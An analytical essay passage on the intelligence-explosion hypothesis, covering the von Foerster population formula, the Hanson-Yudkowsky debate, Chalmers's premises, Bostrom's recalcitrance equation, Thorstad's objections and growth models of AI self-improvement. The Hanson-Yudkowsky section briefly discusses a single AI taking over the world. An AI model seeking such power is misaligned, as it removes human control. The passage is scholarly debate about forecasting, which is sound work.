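The best-known failure among these extrapolations is from 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for world population in *Science*. Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted it to 24 estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, and that it gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

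The forecast had many of the features of a good one. Its average error on past data was about 7 percent, and the stated margin on the date was five and a half years. Von Foerster and his colleagues also tested it on older data and found that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict a date within 30 years of theirs. The forecast did well for decades afterwards. Umpleby's 1987 article was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure from the curve at around 2000, and says that moving doomsday to about 2100 and adjusting one other parameter also gives a reasonably good fit.

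The growth rate gave a much earlier sign that the formula would fail. The formula is very close to N = C/(T − t), where N is population, C is a constant and T is doomsday. Differentiating and dividing by N gives a growth rate of 1/(T − t), or one divided by the years left until doomsday. In 1968, with 58 years left, population had to grow by about 1.7 percent a year to stay on the curve. Roodman reports that actual growth peaked that year at 2.1 percent and has since fallen by half. From about 1979, staying on the curve would have required faster growth than the world had ever had. Population stayed above the curve for a while only because it had previously grown faster than the formula required.

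The same check can be applied to Roodman's curve. In its simple form without random shocks, output rises about sixtyfold each time the number of years left before 2047 falls by a factor of ten. This implies a growth rate of about 1.8 divided by the years left, which gives more than 6 percent for 2019. On the curve, output should have grown about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. This doesn't prove that the acceleration is over, and Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. But population showed the same kind of gap well before it fell below its curve.

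Von Foerster and his colleagues reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their data. That was true in years, but they were also extrapolating from about 3 billion people to infinity, which required the cause of the growth to keep working throughout. For a long time, more people had produced more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. Roodman describes how the last step failed once women in most of the world began having fewer children as living standards rose. Birth rates had already fallen in industrial countries before 1960, so someone who asked about causes could have doubted the forecast when it came out. The fit and the test on Napoleon's data did not reveal this problem because both covered a time when the old cause was mostly intact.

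By contrast, someone in 2008 who extrapolated the improvement of computer chips to 2015 needed only a few more doublings, from the same industry, with human engineers still doing the work. Yudkowsky said at the time that he wouldn't bet against that extrapolation. Forecasts of an explosion in output are closer to the population forecast, since they need many doublings and a cause that may have stopped working. *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* explains that if new ideas get harder to find, even exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. Growth can accelerate if extra output leads to extra people, but that no longer happens in rich countries.

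AI could restore the link, because an economy can't quickly turn money into researchers but could turn it into computers that do research. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* says that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace labour very effectively. It also offers a more modest argument from ignorance: growth has sped up a lot over history and nobody fully understands why, so explosive growth deserves some probability. That seems right, though "some probability" could mean 2 percent or 30. To justify a higher probability, one has to argue that AI will replace researchers, which is an inside view.

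### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later republished as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

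Hanson expected a singularity in which the economy would start doubling every few weeks, but he used the outside view to dispute the idea that one machine would get most of the gains. With each past transition he listed, the group that started the new mode of growth gained a smaller advantage over everyone else. Britain began the industrial revolution but didn't get far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. Hanson attributes the decline mainly to people sharing information better and their economies depending more on one another. An AI that took over the world from somebody's basement would reverse this trend.

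Hanson also cited the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools in order to build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. If tools that improve tools could let a small group take over the world, Engelbart's team seemed to have an ideal chance. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thinks useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he asked why AI would be different.

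Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a mouse makes a programmer a little faster but no smarter. He argued that an AI that improves its own ability to design AI applies the whole gain to the next round of improvement. He found the comparison "flabbergasting" and came to think that he and Hanson disagreed even about how to reason.

Yudkowsky thought the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they understand every part precisely. For homework and building projects, which have many past cases with similar causes, he recommended the outside view. But when the causes change, he thought the best available method was a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and accepting only rough conclusions that the evidence heavily favours.

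Yudkowsky's best example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and they all thought at about the same speed. Yudkowsky argued that if minds running a million times faster took over the work, progress ought to speed up, and a century of data about human engineers would be no reason to doubt it. He declined to say how much faster progress would become. The argument also counts against Kurzweil, who extends the trend smoothly past the point where machines become far smarter than the engineers who sustained it.

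Hanson replied that everyone reasons with abstractions, which pick out some features of a thing and ignore the rest. A hammer and a mask may be alike as wall decorations but completely different as things to carry in a toolbox. An abstraction should therefore be judged by whether it has worked for the purpose at hand. Hanson took his from the study of economic growth, where he said thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had developed his own abstractions about "optimization", and few others had used them. As MinibearRex (2012) summarizes one of Hanson's later posts, people should avoid inventing concepts that apply only to distant things, and should make sure their concepts are useful for nearer things. This argument is strong because someone who invents a concept for an event nobody has seen can't learn from that event that the concept is bad until it is too late.

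Yudkowsky's best reply was that testing a concept doesn't settle which cases it applies to. To use the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, he wrote, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there." Someone can predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock because other people have died that way, or because they know what the poison does to nerves and muscles, even if they have never seen anyone die of it. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson needed the second kind of reasoning to justify putting farming and AI in the same class, and that Hanson was therefore relying on an inside view too.

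Hanson couldn't show that AI belongs in the same class as farming and industry. Economists had tested their concepts on economies in which people did all the research, and the question was whether those concepts would still work when people no longer did all of it. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue, Hanson gave that a probability of between one quarter and one half.

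Yudkowsky couldn't show that his method, reasoning about causes, works. He wondered how often it had beaten a simple trend when the two disagreed, and found it "kinda hard to think of" a historical case. His favourite example of a break with the past was the first molecule that copied itself, but he admitted that he might have expected it to spread through its tidal pool and stop there. The argument about faster engineers is a good reason to expect faster progress, which Hanson already expected, but it doesn't show that the progress would stay within one machine, as Yudkowsky needed it to.

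Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed only two feasible routes to machine intelligence, writing the program by hand and copying a human brain in software. Hanson thought copying brains would probably work first, and Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding. Today's leading systems came from a third route, training neural networks on enormous amounts of data.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came somewhat closer to agreement in the comments under Yudkowsky's later post. Hanson said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the real issue is how well grounded the abstractions are. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and seeing how much they imply about AI. Farming let the same land support more people, who could then have more ideas. AI might also greatly increase the number of minds at work, and it might change how good each mind is at designing the next, which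 farming did not do. The growth series is useful evidence about the effect of more minds but contains almost no evidence about minds that redesign themselves, so a forecast that depends on such redesign has to rest on an argument about causes.

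## What a philosophical argument can establish

In 2010 Chalmers published a detailed argument from causes, which turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises. He wrote that he would not try to give "knockdown arguments", and he mainly wanted to persuade people to take the singularity hypothesis seriously.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses three labels. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified form, his argument is:

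1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these loose limits to make the premises easier to accept. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years of the paper, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

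Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a government ban on the research, and a decision by AI+ systems not to build successors. Chalmers notes that he can't define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because the conclusion would then be only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Under the narrower definition, the conclusion is a substantive claim about what people and machines will be able to do. Someone who expects a lasting ban could still accept the whole argument and believe that AI++ will never exist. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation.

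Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so much faster. In 2012, in a reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the argument from evolution a smaller role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve on hardly any planets, and that anyone who considers the question must live on a planet where it did.

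The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain may not be either, because a more accurate simulation is no cleverer than the original brain. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010 because developers have built today's leading systems by extending machine learning.

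### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. He calls the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator δ, and counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. He argues that each system will create a significantly more intelligent one, and that enough of these steps add up to AI++.

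Most of this argument follows from definitions and mathematical induction. The exception is the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can design something significantly better than its creator could. This claim assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

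Suppose δ is a ratio, each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, and 100 times human intelligence counts as AI++. Since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107, forty-nine generations are enough. The table shows what happens if the first gain is still 10 percent but later gains shrink.

| Size of each percentage gain compared with the one before | Final intelligence, as a multiple of the starting level |
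| --- | --- |
| The same | No limit |
| 98 percent as large | About 130 |
| 95 percent as large | About 7 |
| 50 percent as large | About 1.2 |

If each gain is 98 percent as large as the last, the series still reaches AI++, but at 95 percent it stops far short. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by observing only the first few generations, and analysing the concept of intelligence gives no reason to prefer either number.

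Chalmers suggests restricting the thesis to one kind of system and a limited number of generations, such as a hundred, because he doesn't need it to hold forever. The restricted thesis is easier to believe, but it is still a claim about dozens of consecutive improvements.

The proportionality thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. Suppose four successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, each doubling the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines could score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are then 100, 50 and 33 percent, and the thesis fails, although the machines haven't changed. Chalmers recognises this problem and requires a measure that fits people's intuitive judgements of intelligence. Those judgements are rough even for humans, and nobody has had a chance to form them about machines a hundred times more intelligent than humans.

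For readers who doubt that general intelligence exists, Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on it. Another ability, such as programming, might grow instead, with better programmers creating still better ones and other abilities improving as a result. Anyone who uses this version has to show which other abilities would improve. Systems might become vastly better at programming without becoming better at making peace, though Chalmers thinks they would probably become better at building systems that could do so.

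Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't establish how quickly each generation would follow the last. Chalmers gets the speed from a separate assumption, that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than a brain. Forty-nine generations in thirty years would average about seven months each. If every generation took exactly that long, growth would be exponential, with a constant percentage rate. Chalmers's conclusion is therefore weaker than many versions of the singularity hypothesis, and people who accept it need a further argument to show that the growth rate would rise.

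### Turing and the average person

Chalmers gives one example for the proportionality thesis. He writes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, but that it seems to have had a large effect on what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that the example covers growth at only one moment, near the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that progress was fast then and still expect it to slow later. He also argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that greater intelligence brings proportionately greater design ability.

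Chalmers could drop intelligence and talk only about design ability. But then the machines Turing designed would need design ability of their own, and it isn't obvious that they had any. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, since the computer is evidence that he was much better.

Both objections are good and leave the thesis with very little direct support, but they don't show that it is false. Chalmers also argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the highest possible intelligence, and that designers can leap to distant designs that small improvements would never reach. These are reasons to think that much more intelligent machines are possible, but they give little idea of how large each improvement would be.

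Chalmers has a fallback if the improvements run out early. A mind that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far above humans even without better reasoning. He suggests that the gap would be at least as large as the one between a human and a dog, if not a human and a mouse. This argument avoids the proportionality thesis but requires an equally ambitious claim about hardware.

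Chalmers counted about seven outright sceptics among the 2012 commentators, three of whom engaged with his arguments in detail. The commentators mostly argued about matters other than the proportionality thesis, and he expressed "mild disappointment" that nobody had focused on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close, objecting that a series of ever-smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because every new system must beat its creator by at least δ. This answers the logical objection, but if real improvements shrink below δ, the chain stops, and the claim that every system will create a significantly better one is false.

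A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a useful test of Good's argument. If people taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers replies that ordinary methods may not produce a superteacher at all, that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that human brains have limited capacity. These replies rely on facts about teaching, so believers in a singularity need facts about AI design to show that it is different.

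### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaces the proportionality thesis with an equation. As *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, explains, the rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. With I for intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, the equation is

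dI/dt = O/R.

The equation is close to a definition. If R is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, the equation fits every possible history, including one in which progress stops. A forecast comes only from assumptions about how O and R change.

In Bostrom's 18-month run to infinity, R falls as 1/I. In other words, a system that is twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one more unit. Bostrom's figures fit a model in which human developers supply a constant effort of 1 and the system adds an effort equal to its own intelligence:

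dI/dt = kI(1 + I).

Here k is ln 2/18 per month, which makes intelligence double every 18 months if the developers work alone. Starting from I = 1, the time needed to reach any level is

t = (1/k) ln(2I/(1 + I)).

This gives Bostrom's 7.5 months for the first doubling. As I grows without limit, the fraction in the brackets approaches 2, so t approaches 18 months.

The next table keeps the same starting speed and the same efforts, and changes only the assumption about recalcitrance.

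| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | Time to grow a thousandfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/I | Infinite | Just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 3 | About 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | About 2.1 | About 2,150 years |

Bostrom justifies the first row with Moore's law. If developers put in constant effort and capacity still doubles every 18 months, each additional unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, because sustaining Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Intelligence also failed to keep up with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

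Thorstad's point about effort weakens Bostrom's case less than he thinks. Recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of improvement, but the eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed per doubling. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling at the end of that period therefore took eighteen times the effort but added about three million times as many units. Recalcitrance per transistor fell steeply, roughly as Bostrom assumed.

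Thorstad's objection depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in, among other things, chess and Go ratings. If intelligence rose by the same amount each year while the effort rose eighteenfold, recalcitrance also rose eighteenfold. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Bostrom and Thorstad could agree on all the data and still disagree about recalcitrance, because neither has a measure of intelligence that the other has to accept.

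Bostrom also gives five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Thorstad accepts that three of them describe plausible events: engineers could simplify the first simulated brain, train a system on far more text, or run it on better hardware. He objects that Bostrom over-interprets these events, since each would probably improve a system but none gives a reason to expect rapid improvement over many orders of magnitude. The Library of Congress, for instance, is already part of humanity's shared knowledge and hasn't made humanity superintelligent. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might be enough, and that a system with good general reasoning might use it to improve itself. Thorstad says these merely restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

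That is a fair criticism of Bostrom's case for growth to infinity in 18 months. It weakens Chalmers's conclusion less, because Chalmers allows decades. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence in this model still grows a thousandfold in about 13 years. To get that result, Bostrom would only need to assume that improvements do not become harder. Thorstad argues against that assumption too, because he expects good ideas to become harder to find.

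### Whether data can count against a conceptual argument

One online critic of Thorstad, who also rejects the singularity hypothesis but for different reasons, thinks much of his evidence is irrelevant. Thorstad cites falling productivity in drug research and slower growth in crop yields. The critic answers that believers in the singularity reason from concepts rather than extrapolating trends. In the critic's view, speculative arguments are acceptable because there are no data about machines with general intelligence, and figures about drugs and crops can't refute them.

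Whether this works depends on which steps are conceptual. The table sorts the main claims.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- |
| Unless a defeater intervenes, systems will use their capacities | True by definition |
| Extending an extendible method produces more intelligent systems | True by definition |
| The rate of improvement is effort divided by difficulty | True by definition |
| Enough 10 percent gains add up to a hundredfold gain | Mathematical |
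| People will be able to simulate a brain within centuries | Empirical |
| The first human-level AI will come from an extendible method, or soon lead to one | Empirical |
| Better designers create proportionately better designers | Empirical, about a rate |
| Improvements get easier as intelligence rises | Empirical, about a rate |
| Each generation arrives quickly | Empirical, about a rate |

Data can't refute the conceptual claims, but those claims are compatible with a plateau. Every claim that distinguishes an explosion from a plateau is about a rate. Facts about other kinds of research are relevant to claims about rates, but they are weak evidence if AI research turns out to be different. Chalmers and Bostrom evidently thought history mattered too, because one used Turing as an example and the other Moore's law.

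The critic makes some good points about the quality of Thorstad's evidence. Crop yields might grow more slowly for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas, and Thorstad doesn't show that any particular limit on AI research would stop an intelligence explosion. These points justify giving his data less weight, but not ignoring it. If findings about research can't lower confidence in an explosion, they can't raise it either, so believers couldn't cite recent measurements of AI progress as evidence.

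Conceptual argument is better suited to answering claims that something is impossible. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued against Chalmers that ordinary computers can never create AI++ because they can't create a machine from a higher class, one able to compute things that ordinary computers can't. Chalmers replied that if human minds are ordinary computers in this sense, so are the minds of mice, and the whole range from a mouse to Einstein fits inside one class. Bringsjord had given no reason to think that people are near the top of it. The reply answers his objection without data, but it gives no estimate of how capable machines will become or how quickly.

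### The charge of faith

Bringsjord also thinks that belief in the singularity is a kind of faith. In an early abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, called believers fideists, meaning people who believe something momentous without evidence or even against it. Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord developed the charge with Paul Bello in a chapter of the collection by Eden and colleagues. They compare three standards for believing in a momentous event that nobody has seen:

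- Rationalists need a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable.
- Empiricists need direct perception of the event or being in question, perhaps with some deduction added.
- Fideists believe even though every available argument has at least one premise that is no more likely true than false.

Bringsjord and colleagues accept that Chalmers's argument is valid but dispute its premises. They say that human-level AI isn't certain, because human minds might perform computations that no ordinary computer can. The lack of certainty is real but unimportant, since hardly any claim about future technology is certain. Vinge answered in the same collection that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. He recommended considering several scenarios, then watching for symptoms and benchmarks that would show which is coming true.

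The chapter's case that human-level AI isn't even probable was mostly empirical. In 2012 no computer could converse as well as a bright toddler or turn simple mathematical specifications into programs as well as a beginner. Bringsjord and colleagues conceded that this "isn't much of an argument". Computers can now do both, so anyone who found the evidence persuasive in 2012 should have changed their mind about that premise. The proportionality thesis is still open, because neither ability shows how far improvements will continue.

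They also complained that no believer had explained what would make a machine more intelligent than people rather than just faster. Vinge suggested imagining a machine that could pass for a human in conversation, and then imagining it running much faster. This is a reasonable answer for AI+, but the complaint is still fair for AI++, because the comparison with a mouse, though vivid, doesn't provide a way to measure intelligence.

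In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, an online forum discussion, one reader objected that if Bringsjord thinks the arguments for a singularity are bad, he should rebut them. Someone who offers arguments isn't relying on faith, even if the arguments fail. That seems right about Chalmers, who lists his premises and says where they are weakest. The objection doesn't cover believers who have never looked at the premises. But the label "fideist" concerns only a person's reasons for believing something, not the probability that it is true.

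The chapter's standard for rational belief is also too lenient. Its weakest version requires only that each premise be more likely true than false. Three independent premises, each with a probability of 0.7, would meet that standard, but the chance that all three are true is only about 0.34.

### Multiplying the premises

The probability that several premises are all true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first is true, times the probability of the third if both of those are true, and so on. Turning Chalmers's argument into a forecast of an intelligence explosion takes about five premises:

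1. People build human-level AI.
2. It leads to AI+.
3. Improvements continue as far as AI++.
4. No defeater intervenes.
5. The improvements come fast enough to count as an explosion.

If each of the argument's five premises has a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.33. At 0.9 each, it is 0.59. Choosing 0.9 over 0.8 would be hard to defend for claims like these, yet the choice determines whether an intelligence explosion is judged more likely than not.

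The joint probability of a valid argument's premises is the probability that the argument is sound, meaning that all its premises are true as well. The conclusion can be more probable than that, because it might come true in some other way. Chalmers mentions that people could enhance their own brains, for example. If the premises have a joint probability of 0.33, and there is a 10 percent chance of an explosion when at least one of them is false, the total probability of an explosion is about 0.4. A valid argument therefore sets a minimum for the probability of its conclusion. A sceptic who refutes one premise removes that support but does not show that the conclusion is false.

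Yudkowsky warns in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a probability of 50 percent, which put Trump's chance of winning at about 2 percent. Trump then passed the first four. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

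Yudkowsky thinks that people who reason this way make three mistakes. They forget to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. For example, if Trump won the early contests, then Silver's picture of the voters was wrong, and the later stages would be easier for Trump to win. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the result.

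The last mistake can be very large. Suppose the true probability of an outcome is 0.59 and someone divides it into twenty equally likely stages. Each stage should then have a probability of about 0.974. A cautious person who gives each one 0.9 will estimate the probability of the outcome at about 0.12.

Several readers disliked the word "fallacy", because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. One relayed a report that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, did this all the time. Yudkowsky had ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), calling the multiple-stage fallacy "a way to screw up predictive modeling". That description is better, since the mistakes are in the probabilities people choose.

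Believers can make the opposite mistake, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests in its title. If someone lists ten independent routes to an explosion and gives each a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is about 65 percent. If the correct figure for each route is 2 percent, that chance falls to about 18 percent.

Conditioning on earlier success can raise or lower the probability of later steps toward a singularity. If AI+ arrives sooner than expected, that suggests AI is easier to improve than people thought, and AI++ becomes more likely. But if people reached AI+ only by using up all the good ideas within reach, its arrival would be little evidence about whether AI++ will follow.

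The forty-nine generations in the proportionality example all depend largely on how returns to research change as the systems improve, so it makes more sense to estimate those returns directly than to treat each generation as a separate stage. A sceptic who gave each stage a 95 percent chance of success would calculate only an 8 percent chance of completing them all, but that calculation wrongly assumes that the stages are independent.

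## What a quantitative model adds

Estimating returns to research directly requires first specifying how each improvement affects the speed of the next. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff did this in 1985 with a very simple model, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI programs running on them take over the research behind the doublings. After one doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. The times 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25... add up to 4 years, so computing speed is infinite by then.

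The model makes Good's vague premise, that better machines would build still better ones, specific by assuming that each doubling takes 50 percent as long as the one before. That figure could be wrong. If it were 90 percent, the doubling times would add up to 20 years. If it were 100 percent or more, they would have no finite total, and speed would never become infinite.

### Conditions for a finite date

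Each trip around the feedback loop takes some time and adds to a system's ability. Ord shows that, in general, ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the total time for all the trips is finite and the total gain is infinite. If the total time is infinite, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date. If the total gain is finite, ability levels off however many trips there are.

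Even very large gains in ability per trip can't produce a singularity if the time per trip shrinks too slowly. Suppose the first trip takes a year and the nth takes 1/n years. Those times have no finite total, so there is no singularity even if every trip multiplies ability by a huge and growing factor. But if the nth trip takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ years, the total is about 101 years, and ability becomes infinite by then even if the nth trip adds only 1/n. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that Solomonoff's steady doublings weren't needed either, because it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, though n times as fast is not enough.

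Any real loop probably has a minimum time, so computing speed in Solomonoff's process would never reach infinity, but its growth could still be extremely fast. If no doubling could take less than a month, the process would hit that limit after five doublings, in just under four years. Computing speed would then grow about 4,000-fold every year. Ord finds such a path plausible: growth accelerates while AI shortens the loop, then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off.

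These conditions concern the whole future of the process, so nobody can confirm them by measuring part of it. For example, if some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, and ten percentage points faster each month after that, it would still be finite at every date. Yet after seeing growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the first three months, many people would conclude that it was going to reach infinity.

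### Returns to research

Solomonoff assumed that a doubling always takes the same amount of research. Economists usually drop that assumption and adapt an equation from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = k Rᵃ A¹⁻ᵇ.

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is normally at most 1, since people working on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

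Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the amount of computing power is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort therefore grows in proportion to A, and R = cA for some constant c. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = kcᵃ A¹⁺ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is kcᵃ Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. As the software improves, this rate rises if a is greater than b and falls if a is less than b. So growth accelerates only if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder problems slow it down.

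The table shows three cases, with the borderline case in the middle. All three start at a growth rate that would double A in a year if it stayed constant. In the first case, the growth rate is proportional to A⁰·³, so each doubling takes 2⁻⁰·³, or about 81 percent, of the time the previous one took.

| | a = 0.8, b = 0.5 | a = b | a = 0.5, b = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 19% shorter | Equally long | 23% longer |
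| Time to grow a thousandfold | 4.2 years | 10 years | 34 years |
| Time to grow a millionfold | 4.7 years | 20 years | 303 years |
| Time to reach infinity | 4.8 years | Never | Never |

Solomonoff's model is the case in which a is 1 and b is 0.

The constant k changes only the dates. Doubling it would halve every time in the table, but growth that was slowing down would still slow down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also separates the speed of progress from whether it compounds. It uses a "reproduction number", which is above 1 if the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next and below 1 if they weaken. Progress can therefore be very fast without compounding, and it can start compounding before anyone notices an acceleration.

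The ratio a/b, often called r, is easier to estimate than a and b separately. When growth is steady, r is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of research effort, and an explosion requires r to be above 1.

In this model, the number of AI researchers keeps growing but their ability stays the same, so it isn't strictly an intelligence explosion. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

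### Where Thorstad's objections enter

Thorstad gives four reasons to expect growth to slow, and each of them affects a different part of such a model.

His point that good ideas become harder to find is about b, and he gives three examples. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold.

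These figures are good evidence that b is above zero, but in the model growth slows only if b is above a, and the chip figures suggest it is below. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r roughly 5. The decline does compound, as Thorstad says, but in a feedback loop the research effort compounds too. I wouldn't use 5 as a forecast for AI, because chip research also depends on factories and equipment that AI researchers couldn't multiply as quickly as themselves. Still, the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find doesn't support a slowdown once the researchers multiply along with the product.

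Bottlenecks limit R. Thorstad points out that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes but not the rest, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Similarly, if AI does a fraction p of research work s times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(1 − p + p/s). With p at 0.9, doing that share a hundred times faster gives a speed-up of 9.2, and doing it infinitely fast gives 10. R then stops rising with A, and growth slows for any b above zero. Reducing the share of work that AI can't speed up from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100. Even a tenfold speed-up would be enough for the weak version of the singularity hypothesis.

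Physical limits put a ceiling on A or a minimum on the time for each loop. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if they use too much power, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. The equation above has no ceiling, so it can't produce a plateau for any values of a and b. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) adds such limits by converting power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth into maximum rates of improvement. The effect of a ceiling depends on its height. In the first column of the table, a ceiling a million times above the starting level would leave growth almost unaffected for more than four years.

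Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The survey behind his chess and Go example found the same in protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The objection applies to the step from A to R. If research effort rose only with the logarithm of A, any b above zero would eventually slow growth down. But in the model above, better software can increase research effort without being smarter if it needs less computing power per copy, because more copies can then work at once. The objection then depends on how much the extra copies contribute.

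### Estimates of r, and cloned researchers

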